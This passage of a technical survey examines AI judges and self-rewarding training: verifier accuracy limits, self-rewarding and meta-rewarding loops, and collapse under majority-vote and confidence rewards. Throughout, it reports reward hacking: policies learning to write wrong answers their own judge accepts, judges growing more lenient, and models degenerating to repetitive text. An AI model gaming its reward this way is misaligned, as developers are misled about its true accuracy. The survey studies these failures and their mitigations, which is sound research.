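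To test the limit, Chen and colleagues measured how often Claude Sonnet could solve questions alone and how well it judged another model's answers to them. It solved 26.7% of the five-option research mathematics questions, which limits its AUC to 0.54, and its measured AUC was 0.49, about chance. It solved 56.7% of the factual questions, which gives a limit of 0.78, and its measured AUC was 0.74. Wang's figures also fit the limit. The smallest Qwen2.5 judge solved 60.5% of the school problems, which gives a limit of about 0.80, and its measured AUC was 0.68 with one policy and 0.74 with the other.

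One of five measurements exceeded the limit. Claude Haiku had an AUC of 0.79 against a limit of 0.69 when judging answers to graduate-level science questions. Seeing a worked answer may have helped it judge questions it could not solve alone. The measurement also mixed easy and hard questions, and a judge can get a higher AUC on such a mixture by giving higher marks to answers to easy questions, which the policy more often gets right. On the factual questions, comparing only answers to the same question lowered Sonnet's AUC from 0.86 to 0.74. The lower figure matters for GRPO because any bonus for an easy question cancels out within a group.

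Published benchmark scores can make a judge look more capable than it is. Sonnet got 84% of the science questions right when unfinished attempts were excluded and 62.6% when they counted as failures. The questions it failed to finish were mainly ones it couldn't solve, so a developer who relied on the 84% figure would overestimate its ability as a judge.

The theory covers questions with one right answer, judged without a rubric or outside evidence, so it does not cover tasks like summarization, which have no single right answer. Checking is sometimes much easier than solving, for example when a judge can test one step of a proof or notice that the units are wrong. A good AUC before training also does not guarantee that the judge will stay reliable under sustained optimization, a question that Chen and colleagues leave open.

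In a small test, a judge decided which revisions to an agent's written instructions to keep. On factual questions, a judge that could tell right answers from wrong ones accepted no harmful revisions but rejected 44% of the useful ones. On mathematics, where the judge could not tell right answers from wrong ones, the agent scored 23.8% with the final instructions, compared with 35.0% when revisions were accepted at random. Each test was repeated only two or three times, so the sizes of these effects are uncertain.

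### Judges that fall behind

Like frozen reward models, fixed judges become outdated. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) measured this with olympiad-style mathematics problems. They trained judges to pick the correct answer from a pair, using answers from older models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. They then tested the judges on answers from mostly newer, stronger models that solved 42% to 50%.

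Nine judges, made by applying three training methods to three base models, were trained on older models' answers. All nine did worse on stronger models' answers, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points. Part of this loss came from out-of-date training data, since judges trained on the stronger models' answers did 0.3 to 7.6 points better on them. Some of it may also be because a strong model's mistakes are harder to spot. The judges trained on the stronger answers lost less on the older ones, at most 3.3 points, and some improved.

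These shifts came from replacing one set of models with another, none of which had been optimized against the judges. In training, the loss of accuracy could be larger and come sooner. Wang's experiment adjusted the judges' scores to match the true rate of correct answers before training began, but within 150 steps most of the judges were accepting over three-quarters of wrong solutions. *Calibrated Decision Rewards* (2026) therefore sets a stricter standard for a good judge. About 80% of the answers the judge scores at 0.8 should be correct, and this should remain true as the policy changes.

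A judge's familiarity with the policy's answers can matter more than its size. *Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) studies models that answer questions about images. It describes a judge built from a 7-billion-parameter policy's own network and trained on that policy's answers. This judge picked out correct answers more accurately than a larger external judge on 12 of 14 question sets.

A capable, up-to-date judge can still be working from incomplete instructions. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with rubric rewards and had three frontier judges from different model families check the results. Weak training judges increasingly gave credit for criteria that the answers only partly met. Stronger judges greatly reduced this problem, but even they preferred the trained policy when they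 used the rubric and the original model when they did not. The trained policy's answers had become more complete, which the rubrics rewarded, but less accurate, concise and relevant. Similarly, if the summarizer's rubric listed the points to cover but left out brevity, even a flawless judge would keep giving full marks as the summaries grew longer.

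## Models that judge their own answers

When the policy judges its own answers, training changes both its answers and its judgments. The judgments may improve along with the answers, or both may get worse.

### The self-rewarding loop

The best-known version of this method comes from researchers at Meta and New York University. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, argued that a frozen reward model holds the policy back because it cannot improve during training. They started with Llama 2 70B and trained it on two small data sets. One had 3,200 prompts with good human-written answers. The other had 1,630 examples of judging, in which a model had explained and scored an answer and its scores agreed with people's rankings. The resulting model, M1, could both answer questions and judge answers. Each round of training then went as follows:

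1. A model writes new prompts in the style of the original ones. (In the main experiments this was a separate, fixed model.)
2. The current model writes four answers to each prompt.
3. The same model scores each answer out of five, adding points for relevance, coverage, usefulness, clarity and expertise. It does this three times, and the scores are averaged.
4. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers become a preference pair, unless their scores are equal.
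5. DPO trains the model on these pairs, and the trained model starts the next round.

M1's judgments supplied 3,964 pairs for training M2, and M2's supplied 6,942 for training M3. The table shows each model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo, as judged by GPT-4, and how often the model ranked two answers in the same order as people did.

| Model | Win rate | Judging accuracy | Average answer length (characters) |
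|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | 9.9% | 78.7% | 1,092 |
| M2 | 15.4% | 80.4% | 1,552 |
| M3 | 20.4% | 81.7% | 2,552 |

The model got better at judging even though it received no further examples of judging. Yuan and colleagues suggest that a model that gets better at following instructions also gets better at following the instructions for judging. But the improvement was only three points, and they measured it on human-written answers from the collection that had supplied the training data. They did not measure how accurately the model judges its own answers, which is what it has to do during training.

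The win rates are also hard to interpret because answers more than doubled in length, and GPT-4 may have favoured the longer ones, as the researchers acknowledge. They compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and also found that later models did better, but people can favour long answers too. On a benchmark of conversations marked out of ten, scores for writing, humanities and similar tasks rose from 8.55 to 9.10 between M1 and M3, while scores for mathematics, code and reasoning rose only from 3.83 to 4.17. Accuracy on the GSM8K school mathematics problems fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. Yuan and colleagues conclude that their method mainly helps a model make better use of what it already knows.

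Within each round, the researchers also had another company's model, Claude 2, compare successive versions, and used those comparisons to decide when to stop training. They ran only three rounds and left open whether reward hacking would appear in longer runs.

### Training the judge as well

The pairs in this loop train the model to answer, and any improvement in judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), from a group that included researchers at Meta, trains both answering and judging. The same model has a third role as a *meta-judge*, which compares two judgments of one answer and decides which applies the marking criteria better.

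For each prompt, the model writes seven answers and judges each one eleven times. The meta-judge then compares the judgments of the answer whose scores vary most, because that is the answer the judge is least sure about. Each judgment gets a rating from these comparisons, as chess players do from their games. The highest-rated and lowest-rated judgments form a preference pair for training the judge. DPO trains the model on this pair and the usual pair of answers.

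The researchers also controlled length, so that a long answer could not beat a shorter one by a few hundredths of a point. Suppose the best answer to a prompt scores 4.8 and the worst 4.0. At the setting used in the final round, the preferred answer is the shortest one scoring at least 4.48, and the rejected answer is the longest one scoring 4.32 or less.

The experiments started from Llama 3 8B and compared this method with plain self-rewarding, using the same length control for both. AlpacaEval 2 consists mostly of everyday requests, while Arena-Hard has harder ones. The AlpacaEval 2 win rates below are adjusted for length.

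| Round | AlpacaEval 2, self-rewarding | AlpacaEval 2, meta-rewarding | Arena-Hard, self-rewarding | Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25.5% | 25.5% | 24.2% | 24.2% |
| 1 | 26.9% | 27.9% | 23.2% | 25.1% |
| 2 | 30.4% | 32.7% | 26.3% | 27.4% |
| 3 | 34.9% | 35.5% | 28.2% | 27.6% |
| 4 | 35.5% | 39.4% | 27.3% | 29.1% |

Answers stayed at about 2,000 characters, so these gains are more convincing than the earlier ones. Plain self-rewarding had nearly levelled off by the fourth round. The advantage of meta-rewarding is less certain, because the Arena-Hard scores have margins of error of about two points and the judge improved only modestly. On 170 pairs of answers where GPT-4 had a clear preference, the judge's agreement with GPT-4 rose from 51.5% to 57.4% over four rounds, compared with 50% expected by chance.

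Training the judge also made it more generous. Before any of this training, the meta-judge preferred the judgment that gave the higher mark 63% of the time. After one round it did so 98% of the time. This rewarded the judge for generosity, and its average mark rose from 4.1 to over 4.7 out of five. As more answers approach full marks, the marks become less useful for telling which is better. The meta-judge also increasingly chose whichever judgment came first. The researchers trained the judge only in the first two rounds, and in the last two they trained the model only on pairs of answers.

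This is a simple form of self-reinforcement, in which the model's preference for high marks in one role produced high marks in another. An outside evaluator would have avoided that loop but might not have produced better results overall. When a separate 34-billion-parameter reward model chose the pairs in the first round, the length-adjusted win rate was 24.6%, below the starting point, perhaps because the reward model favoured long answers.

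### Comparing the judge with its earlier self

Without outside labels, a developer can still check whether the judge contradicts itself from one round to the next. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *CREAM*, have both the current model and the previous round's model rank the same five answers. Let $C$ be the average share of pairs that the two models put in the same order. Training then minimizes

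$$C\,L(\text{best preferred to worst})+(1-C)\,L(\text{worst preferred to best})$$

where $L$ is the DPO loss. This works like the soft labels in Constitutional AI. If $C$ is 1, the model learns the current ranking as usual. If $C$ is 0.5, the two models agree no more than chance would predict, and training pushes the model towards treating the best and worst answers as equally good.

The models in these tests had only 7 or 8 billion parameters and were poor at judging answers in words, so Wang, He and colleagues scored an answer by how much more likely the current model was to produce it than the starting model was. (*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026), which offers theoretical guarantees for iterative self-rewarding, also uses the model's own probabilities as the reward. The next section covers such rewards.) The table gives average accuracy on five sets of questions. The external evaluator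 was a separate reward model with access to the correct answers.

| Training | Llama 3, round 1 | Llama 3, round 2 | Llama 2, round 1 | Llama 2, round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain self-rewarding | 81.0% | 80.7% | 48.0% | 40.1% |
| CREAM | 81.7% | 83.4% | 48.8% | 50.5% |
| External evaluator | 83.1% | 82.1% | 58.9% | 59.4% |

Llama 3 started at 80.2% and Llama 2 at 49.4%. Compared with these scores, plain self-rewarding made little difference to the stronger model and seriously harmed the weaker one. CREAM prevented the harm but fell far short of the external evaluator's results for Llama 2. A judge can be consistent and still be wrong, and CREAM's rankings were right at most about 70% of the time.

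Other variants change where the answer pairs come from or what the judge scores. When one model writes both answers in a pair, they may become so alike that the model learns little from the difference. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) takes the rejected answers from past versions of the model and the preferred answers from future versions. In its first iteration, this method scored 11.3% on Arena-Hard, compared with 7.7% for plain self-rewarding. To improve on self-rewarding's weak results in mathematics, *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) has the model judge each step of its reasoning instead of only the finished answer.

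### What the shared parameters add

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to answer safely, to find out how much more damage a bad judge does when it is also the model being trained (*Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization*). At the start, GPT-5, which served as the reference standard, rated 89.9% of the model's answers as safe and agreed with 84.8% of the model's own verdicts on them.

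The researchers corrupted some of the model's verdicts in the first round and trained on the result. They then continued training in two branches. In one, the updated model judged its own answers, as in ordinary self-rewarding. In the other, a frozen copy of the original model judged them. The researchers corrupted no verdicts after the first round. The table shows how much the share of safe answers changed over the next two rounds.

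| Correct labels in round one | Later change, self-judge | Later change, frozen judge |
|---|---|---|
| 80.6% | −1.6 points | about 0 |
| 76.3% | −7.2 points | about 0 |
| 72.1% | −12.8 points | −0.1 points |
| 67.8% | −9.2 points | −0.4 points |
| 17.0% | −48.8 points | −6.0 points |

The first update used labels that were 72.1% correct and lowered the model's score by only half a point. But it also changed the self-judge, which then mislabelled the next round's answers, while the frozen judge was as accurate as before the corruption. The experiment is good evidence that shared parameters can turn a temporary fault into a lasting one. A frozen judge that was bad from the start would not recover this way.

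When the researchers did not alter the labels, the model with shared parameters did slightly better. Over three rounds, the share of safe answers rose to 92.2% with the self-judge and 91.5% with the frozen judge, and GPT-5's agreement with the self-judge rose to 91.1%. Each result comes from a single run, so the 0.7-point difference could be due to chance.

The smaller Llama 3.2 3B became much less safe even without deliberate corruption. It began with 88.6% safe answers, nearly as many as the larger model, but only 71.8% of its verdicts were correct. Since no more than 11.4% of its answers were unsafe, it must have made most of those mistakes by rejecting safe answers. After three rounds, only 45.4% of its answers were safe. CREAM slowed the decline, but the model still finished at 56.4%. Good initial answers therefore don't guarantee that a model can judge well enough to train itself.

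The accuracy a judge needs varies with the model and the task. Zhu and colleagues describe a range of accuracy over which improvement turns into decline. For the 8-billion-parameter model on this task, that range was roughly 72% to 81% correct labels. They also tested protecting the judge by removing half of the part of each update that would change its verdicts on 16 sample answers. With this protection, the smaller model finished at 84.4% safe answers, compared with 45.4% without it, but was still below its starting point.

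A little outside information can also stop the decline. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026), a model earned rewards for its own solutions when it judged them correct. Its accuracy improved at first but collapsed in long runs while the reward kept rising, because the model had learned to write wrong solutions that it would judge correct. Putting the correct answer in the judge's prompt for 1% of the problems prevented the collapse.

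### A self-judge checked against the answer key

Zhou measured this kind of failure in the experiment from the last section. The main policy, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters, had to answer GSM8K problems in a fixed format with no room to reason at length. In each of two rounds, the model wrote four answers to each of 128 problems and judged them without an answer key, and Zhou used DPO to train it to prefer the answers it had accepted to those it had rejected. Zhou then checked the model's answers to 1,319 other problems against the key.

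Before training, the judge accepted 71.6% of the answers and 20.9% were right. After training, it accepted 93.8% and 20.2% were right, averaged over three runs. A developer who saw only the judge's verdicts would have thought the model had nearly mastered the problems.

The size of this gap follows from the judge's two kinds of error. Let $a$ be the policy's accuracy, $f$ the judge's false-positive rate, and $m$ its false-negative rate, the share of right answers that it rejects. The judge accepts a fraction $1-m$ of the right answers and a fraction $f$ of the wrong ones, so its pass rate is

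$$p=a(1-m)+(1-a)f$$

Subtracting the true accuracy gives the gap:

$$p-a=(1-a)f-am$$

Before training, $f$ was 0.651 and $m$ was 0.036, which gives a gap of $0.791\times0.651-0.209\times0.036$, or 0.51. Most of the problem therefore existed before training. In one run, training raised $f$ to 0.906 and left $m$ almost unchanged. With accuracy at 0.202, the formula gives a gap of 0.72, close to the average of 0.735 that Zhou measured.

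Since $f$ can't exceed 1 and $m$ can't be negative, the gap is at most $1-a$, the ceiling from the last section. The table compares this ceiling, calculated from accuracy before training, with the gap after training.

| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Ceiling on gap | Gap after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4B, reasoning suppressed | 21% | 79 points | 74 points |
| 8B, reasoning suppressed | 32% | 68 points | 62 points |
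| 4B, full reasoning, variant of GSM8K | 84% | 16 points | 9 points |
| 4B, TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 89% | 11 points | −4 points |

On TruthfulQA, the judge rejected enough right answers to understate the policy's accuracy slightly. With full reasoning, the gap was small because the policy gave few wrong answers, but the judge was still unreliable and accepted 54% of them. This result comes from a single run. Today's leading models would make few mistakes on these problems, so the result matters most for tasks that a policy still usually gets wrong.

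Two controls support the claim that training against the judge caused the inflation. In the first, Zhou froze the original 4-billion-parameter judge and showed it wrong answers from before and after training on a subset of 128 problems. Its false-positive rate was 65% for the earlier answers and 89% for the later ones. The judge had not changed, so the answers must have become more convincing. They had become shorter on average, and their mistakes were in the arithmetic, so padding doesn't explain the effect. In the second control, Zhou used the same algorithm and data but rewarded the policy for matching the answer key. The gap between pass rate and accuracy stayed almost the same, and accuracy rose by about 3 points.

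The next table shows how other judges responded to the 4-billion-parameter policy's wrong answers in one of the three runs. The panel accepted an answer only if all three of its members (Qwen3 4B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B) accepted it.

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted, before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B (the policy's own model) | 65% | 91% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 57% |
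| Gemma 3 12B | 76% | 92% |
| Qwen3 14B | 57% | 77% |
| Panel of three families | 44% | 55% |

The panel did best in this run, and it accepted 65% of wrong answers on average across all three runs. If the three judges' mistakes had been independent, the panel would still have accepted 47% of the wrong answers ($0.91\times0.57\times0.92$). Much of its failure therefore came from how lenient the individual judges were, and the rest came from mistakes they shared. Using the panel as the training reward raised the share of wrong answers it accepted from 41% to 73%. A 14-billion-parameter judge that was not used in training also accepted more of them (85%, up from 56%).

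Inflation does not occur in every run. Zhou repeated the experiment five times with Gemma 3 12B as both policy and judge. In three runs the judge's pass rate rose by 16 to 21 points with no significant change in accuracy, but in the other two it did not rise. The largest policy in any of these experiments had 14 billion parameters, so it is uncertain how often a much larger model would fail this way.

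### Committing to an answer first

Asking the judge to be more careful did little. When Zhou told it to work out the problem again and reject the answer if unsure, it still accepted 71.9% of wrong answers. Zhou then required the judge to write down its own answer before comparing, and counted the policy's answer as right only if the two matched. This cut the share of wrong answers accepted to 1.2%, even though the judge could see the policy's answer throughout.

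A judge that solves the problem independently, like the one Chen, Wei and colleagues modelled, can't have a false-positive rate higher than the share of problems it gets wrong, which was about 7% here. The judge that was merely told to solve the problem again had a rate of 71.9%, so it must have been relying on the answer it was shown.

The same method worked as a training reward. Zhou repeated the training with a judge that solved each problem without seeing the policy's answer. The judge accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, and its scores did not inflate. The model's accuracy barely changed, so a reliable reward was not enough on its own to improve its mathematics.

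The remedy worked so well partly because of how Zhou designed the experiment. With its reasoning suppressed, the policy solved about a fifth of the test problems, while the same model got 93% right as a judge solving them on its own. A policy that already reasons as well as it can would have no such advantage as its own judge. Its judge would also be more likely to repeat the policy's mistakes, which would violate the assumption behind the 7% limit that the judge's answer is independent of the policy's.

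Writing its own solution first can make a judge overrate answers even more when it cannot solve the task. In a test on programming problems, a 1.7-billion-parameter model wrote 16 programs for each problem, a judge picked the best one, and Zhou ran hidden tests on it. When the same small model was the judge, its pass rate for the chosen programs was 59 points higher than the hidden tests showed, and writing its own solution first widened the gap to 64 points. For an 8-billion-parameter judge, the same step reduced the gap from 38 points to 23. The method also needs answers that can be matched exactly. Two good summaries of an article will almost never be identical, so a judge can't check one by writing another.

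### Inflated scores without training

In the programming test, picking the judge's favourite program was enough to inflate the score, without changing any model's parameters. With the smallest judge, the gap grew from 20 points for a single program to 59 points for the judge's favourite of 16, while the share of chosen programs that passed the hidden tests rose only from 27% to 29%.

Repeated revision can have a similar effect. Constitutional AI used a model's revisions of its own answers as training data, but many systems simply have a model criticize and rewrite its work until the score is high enough. Pan, He and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement*, using 23 college application essays that people had written. One copy of a model, either GPT-3.5 or GPT-4, scored the essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and another copy rewrote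 it. The two copies repeated this five times. Separately, 23 people with a background in the humanities scored the essays using the same criteria, three to each version. No one read more than one version of the same essay, so they could not reward it merely for having changed.

GPT-3.5 and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. Over the revisions, GPT-3.5's scores rose well above the human ones and stayed high, while the human scores fell in the last round. Both rated grammar and punctuation as steadily improving. For depth, detail and style, the human readers saw either no further improvement or a decline after the first revision.

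When Pan and colleagues showed GPT-3.5 one essay at a time, without the earlier drafts and comments, its scores stayed close to the human ones, so the inflation was not simply due to general leniency. They also varied how many earlier rounds the writer and the judge could see. The inflation was clear when both saw the same number, and worse with three rounds than with one. When one saw more than the other, the gap between the judge's scores and the human readers' was no longer statistically significant, but with only 23 essays, some inflation may have remained. Pan and colleagues suspect that a shared history leads the two copies of the model to misread the criteria in the same way. The judge may also have given credit for following its advice, whether or not the advice had improved the essay.

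GPT-4 inflated its scores less, and human readers thought its later revisions were improving. Both models are now old, so the experiment is weak evidence of how large the effect would be today. Whether the effect raises or lowers scores may also depend on what text the judge is given. Kapetanovic and colleagues found that most judges gave lower marks to a text labelled as a revision of a failed attempt, whereas Pan's judge was given the whole exchange and gave higher marks. Judging each draft in a new conversation, without its history, would remove the influence in both cases.

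## Rewards taken from a model's confidence or agreement with itself

Rewards based on a model's confidence, or on agreement among its attempts, need neither labels nor a judge, and unlike self-judging, they don't require the model to review its answers. They are simple enough that researchers can work out mathematically where training will lead.

### Agreement as a reward

The best-known method of this kind is test-time reinforcement learning. In *TTRL*, Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained models directly on benchmark questions without the answers. For each question, the model writes 64 solutions, and a program finds the most common final answer. A solution gets a reward of 1 if it ends in that answer and 0 otherwise, and GRPO trains the model on 32 of the solutions.

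The gains in math were large. Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult competition problems, and from 46.7% to 83.4% on the easier MATH-500. On graduate-level science questions, it fell from 29.1% to 27.7%. *CoRE* (2026), which proposes a refinement of the vote, found that plain majority voting produced an average gain of 20.4 points across 42 model-benchmark pairs.

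The AIME result looks odd because the most common answer, which served as the label, was right on only 37% of the problems when training began. Zuo and colleagues point out that a wrong label still produces many correct rewards. If the label is 12 and the true answer is 30, a solution ending in 45 correctly gets 0. The model's wrong answers were so scattered that 92% of the rewards were correct. That figure overstates the quality of the signal. When the label is wrong, only wrong solutions earn a 1, so the update still moves the model towards a wrong answer.

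### How confidence rewards sharpen a policy

Voting needs answers that a program can match, so it would not work for the summarizer, but confidence rewards don't have this requirement. *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* (2025) uses *self-certainty*, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary. Related rewards favour low entropy, meaning little uncertainty about the next token, or a high probability for the whole response.

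That last reward is the easiest to analyse, and Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, used it to explain how a model can improve without outside information. With the usual KL penalty, the optimal policy weights each output's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$. If the reward is the log-probability under the starting model, this gives

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y|x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,e^{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)/\beta}=\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)^{\,1+1/\beta}$$

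The update raises every probability to a power above one and rescales the results to add up to one. With $\beta=1$ the power is two, so an answer at 60%, whose only rival is at 40%, rises to $0.36/(0.36+0.16)$, or 69%. If each new model serves as the starting model for the next round, the answer reaches 84% in the second round and 96% in the third. The calculation doesn't depend on which answer is right, so the rival falls from 40% to 4% over the three rounds even if it is correct.

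Majority voting has a similar effect. He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, show that the optimal update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by $e^{1/\beta}$. With $\beta=1$, the 60% answer rises to 80%, 92% and 97% over three updates. They prove that repeated updates drive the majority answer's probability to 100% if the majority never changes and each update increases its share. They also show that the other confidence rewards sharpen the starting model's preferences in much the same way.

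The rewards can still favour different answers. Suppose a model reaches answer A 60% of the time through a hundred equally likely solutions, and answer B 40% of the time, always in the same words. Majority voting strengthens A. Squaring the probability of each full solution gives A a total weight of $100\times0.006^2=0.0036$ and B a weight of $0.4^2=0.16$, so B ends up with 98% of the total.

A fully sharpened model always gives the answer it originally gave most often. Its accuracy then equals the share of questions on which that answer is right, so sharpening raises average accuracy if this share exceeds the model's starting accuracy. On AIME the share was 37% and the starting accuracy was 12.9%, so sharpening alone could account for most of the rise to 40.2%. Average accuracy can therefore improve even when the most common answer is wrong on most questions, but the model also becomes more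 confident in those wrong answers.

Sharpening the model's answers to each question separately can't explain all of Zuo and colleagues' results. On another competition set, a smaller model's average accuracy after training was more than 20 points above the starting model's majority-vote accuracy, so many of its most common answers must have changed. Its solutions to the easiest MATH-500 problems also shrank from about 2,300 tokens to 620. Part of the gain may come from a general tendency to finish with an answer in the expected form.

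Huang and colleagues acknowledge their "tacit assumption" that a model's most likely response is useful knowledge. They found some support for it in competition mathematics, where the small model Phi-3.5-Mini gave noticeably higher probabilities to its correct solutions than to its incorrect ones.

### A convergence proof about confidence

*Why Self-Rewarding Works* proves that repeated self-rewarding converges. The reward in the proof is again the log-probability that the current model gives to its own response. A prompt counts as a failure if the final model gives its own most likely response a probability of $1-\delta$ or less. After $T$ rounds with $n$ pairs of responses each, the share of failures is, apart from constants and logarithmic factors, at most

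$$\frac{1}{\gamma\,\delta}\left(\frac{1}{\sqrt{cn}}+q^{\,T-1}\sqrt{\frac{\kappa_0}{n}}\right),\qquad q=\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-1/2}$$

Here $c$ is the lowest probability that any model in the run assigns to its top response on any prompt, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the top response and the runner-up. $\kappa_0$ is the average of $1$ divided by the starting model's top probability, so it is large when that probability tends to be low.

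Since $q$ is below one, the second term shrinks exponentially with the number of rounds, and the paper concludes that self-rewarding overcomes a poor start. But the definition of $c$ includes the starting model, so $1/c$ is at least as large as $\kappa_0$. The first term, which more rounds do not reduce, therefore still depends on how unsure the model was at the start.

The theorem is about internal consistency, and its bound does not refer to correct answers. A model that answered every prompt wrongly with 99.9% confidence would count as a complete success for any $\delta$ above 0.001. The paper describes the early rounds as "not aimed at fitting an external true preference".

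Linking it to correctness requires also assuming that the final model's top response is right on some large share $a$ of prompts. If the share of failures is $\varepsilon$, accuracy is then at least $(a-\varepsilon)(1-\delta)$. With $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 5%, this guarantees 81% accuracy when $a$ is 90% and 24% when $a$ is 30%. A developer can estimate $a$ from the starting model only by also assuming that training rarely changes which response is on top.

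### Early gains and later collapse

He et al. tested five of these rewards on Qwen3-1.7B-Base, using about 17,000 mathematics problems. At first, training with majority votes matched training with the answer key. Later, the reward kept rising while accuracy on separate competition problems fell.

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had seen the same thing on the same problems with the larger Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then collapsed, just as the reward and the KL divergence jumped. The model eventually wrote almost random text followed by the same final answer, whatever the problem. This is an optimal policy under the reward, because a model that gives the same answer every time always agrees with itself.

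The five rewards failed in different ways in He and colleagues' tests, depending on what else could raise the score.

| Reward | What raises it | How training failed |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | More solutions with the same final answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Token probabilities far from an even spread | Gradual decline |
| Probability of the whole response | Fewer and likelier tokens | Very short answers |
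| Average log-probability per token | Likelier tokens | Repetitive text |
| Low entropy per token | More predictable tokens | Repetitive text |

*Learning to Reason without External Rewards* had argued that computing self-certainty from the current model, instead of a frozen one, guards against exploitation. Self-certainty still failed in these tests, though it was one of the two slowest rewards to do so.

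He and colleagues then varied the sampling temperature, the batch size, the KL penalty and the number of solutions per problem. Nearly every setting eventually led to a decline. When they combined the most stable choices, the model still collapsed after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the data. Most of these settings change how fast the policy moves towards full agreement, but full agreement earns the maximum reward whether or not the answer is right. A KL penalty against the original model could stop this movement partway. With $\beta=1$, the answer that started at 60% would stop at 80%, but a penalty that strong would limit useful sharpening just as much.

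The researchers also trained the model on 25 problems one at a time, with log-probability as the reward. On 22 of them, the model kept its original answer and became more confident in it. Of the other three answers, two changed from wrong to right and one from right to wrong.

### Close contests between answers

The proof by He and colleagues assumes that the initial majority stays in the lead. When two answers are close and each vote uses only a few samples, chance can change the leader. Hwang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *The Race Is Decided Early!*, calculated how often this happens. If each answer has its own adjustable score (a *logit*, which the model converts into a probability), the runner-up wins with probability

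$$1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\text{gap}}{\bar\sigma\sqrt{\eta}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, the gap is the initial difference between the two leaders' logits, $\eta$ is the size of each training step and $\bar\sigma$ measures the noise of the votes. In one simulated case with eight samples per vote, the runner-up won 30% of the time. Steps a quarter as large would reduce that to about 15%, because the outcome would then depend on more votes.

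In a real network, an update to one answer also shifts the others. Hwang and colleagues accounted for this effect and forecast, before training, which multiple-choice option each of three language models would settle on. Their forecasts were better than those of a statistical model fitted to the outcomes afterwards. For 1,792 questions, they also continued training after one answer had reached 95%, and no other answer overtook it.

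### How much exploration prevents collapse

An obvious response is to add a term that keeps the policy's probability spread over several answers. Hwang and Hwang (2026), in *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?*, worked out how strong this term must be. In their simplest model, a question has $n$ possible answers, and the reward for an answer is the probability that another sample agrees with it. The added term, of strength $c$, pulls all the probabilities towards $1/n$.

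Suppose the leading answer has probability $M$ and the others share the rest equally. The reward raises the leader's logit at a rate of $M(1-M)\frac{nM-1}{n-1}$, and the smoothing term lowers it at a rate of $c\,\frac{nM-1}{n}$. The two balance when

$$c=\frac{n}{n-1}\,M(1-M)$$

The right-hand side equals $1/n$ when all answers are equally likely ($M=1/n$), and it peaks at $\frac{n}{4(n-1)}$ when $M$ is one half. These two values separate three regimes, which the table gives for ten possible answers.

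| Strength of smoothing | Result |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | The answer that leads at the start comes to dominate |
| 0.10 to 0.28 | The result depends on the start; a leader with 20% takes over unless $c$ exceeds 0.18 |
| Above 0.28 | All ten answers become equally likely |

The least smoothing is therefore needed early, before any answer has a large lead. But in this model, successful smoothing leaves the policy with no preference among answers. The thresholds also depend on the reward, and are 0.36 and 0.77 for majority voting with 16 samples.

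Hwang and Hwang also studied a bonus for rare answers, equal to minus the logarithm of an answer's share of the group, scaled by a coefficient $c$. If seven answers in a group of eight match, each of them earns a reward of 1 plus a bonus of $c\log(8/7)$, while the eighth earns only a bonus of $c\log 8$. The rare answer earns more than the majority answer when $c\log 7>1$, or when $c$ is above about 0.51.

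This threshold applies if the developer adds the bonus to the reward before GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. If the developer adds it afterwards, the division enlarges only the majority reward, since the standard deviation is below one. The bonus then needs a coefficient two to three times as large.

They tested the bonus with Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 128 MATH-500 problems, chosen so that the model's most common answer was wrong on half of them. After 200 steps of ordinary majority-vote training, 66% to 79% of the problems they tracked had collapsed onto one answer. A bonus with a coefficient of 0.6, added before the division, kept that share below 2% in all six runs. When they added the same bonus after the division, 62% to 77% collapsed.

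With the effective bonus, at least one of 32 sampled answers was correct on 71.0% of the problems, compared with 56.1% without it. But the bonus removed most of the gain in single-answer accuracy, which rose from 35.4% before training to 36.5% with the bonus and 48.1% without it.

Keeping correct answers available helps only if there is a way to identify them. When a separate reward model chose the best of 32 answers, accuracy was 56.9% after training with the bonus, 52.6% after training without it, and 60.3% for the model before training, so a developer using that reward model on these problems would have done best to skip the training. Hwang and Hwang also prove that, for a single question in their model, exploration that treats all answers alike never changes their ranking. It can stop a correct minority answer from disappearing, but it can't make that answer more likely than a wrong majority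 answer.

### Why more training problems can cause collapse

The number of training problems also matters. In runs of 600 steps each, He and colleagues varied it from 32 to 16,384. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems but learned to exploit the reward with 512 or more. Training on the 40 problems of a competition benchmark, as in test-time use, was also stable and improved scores on that benchmark and another.

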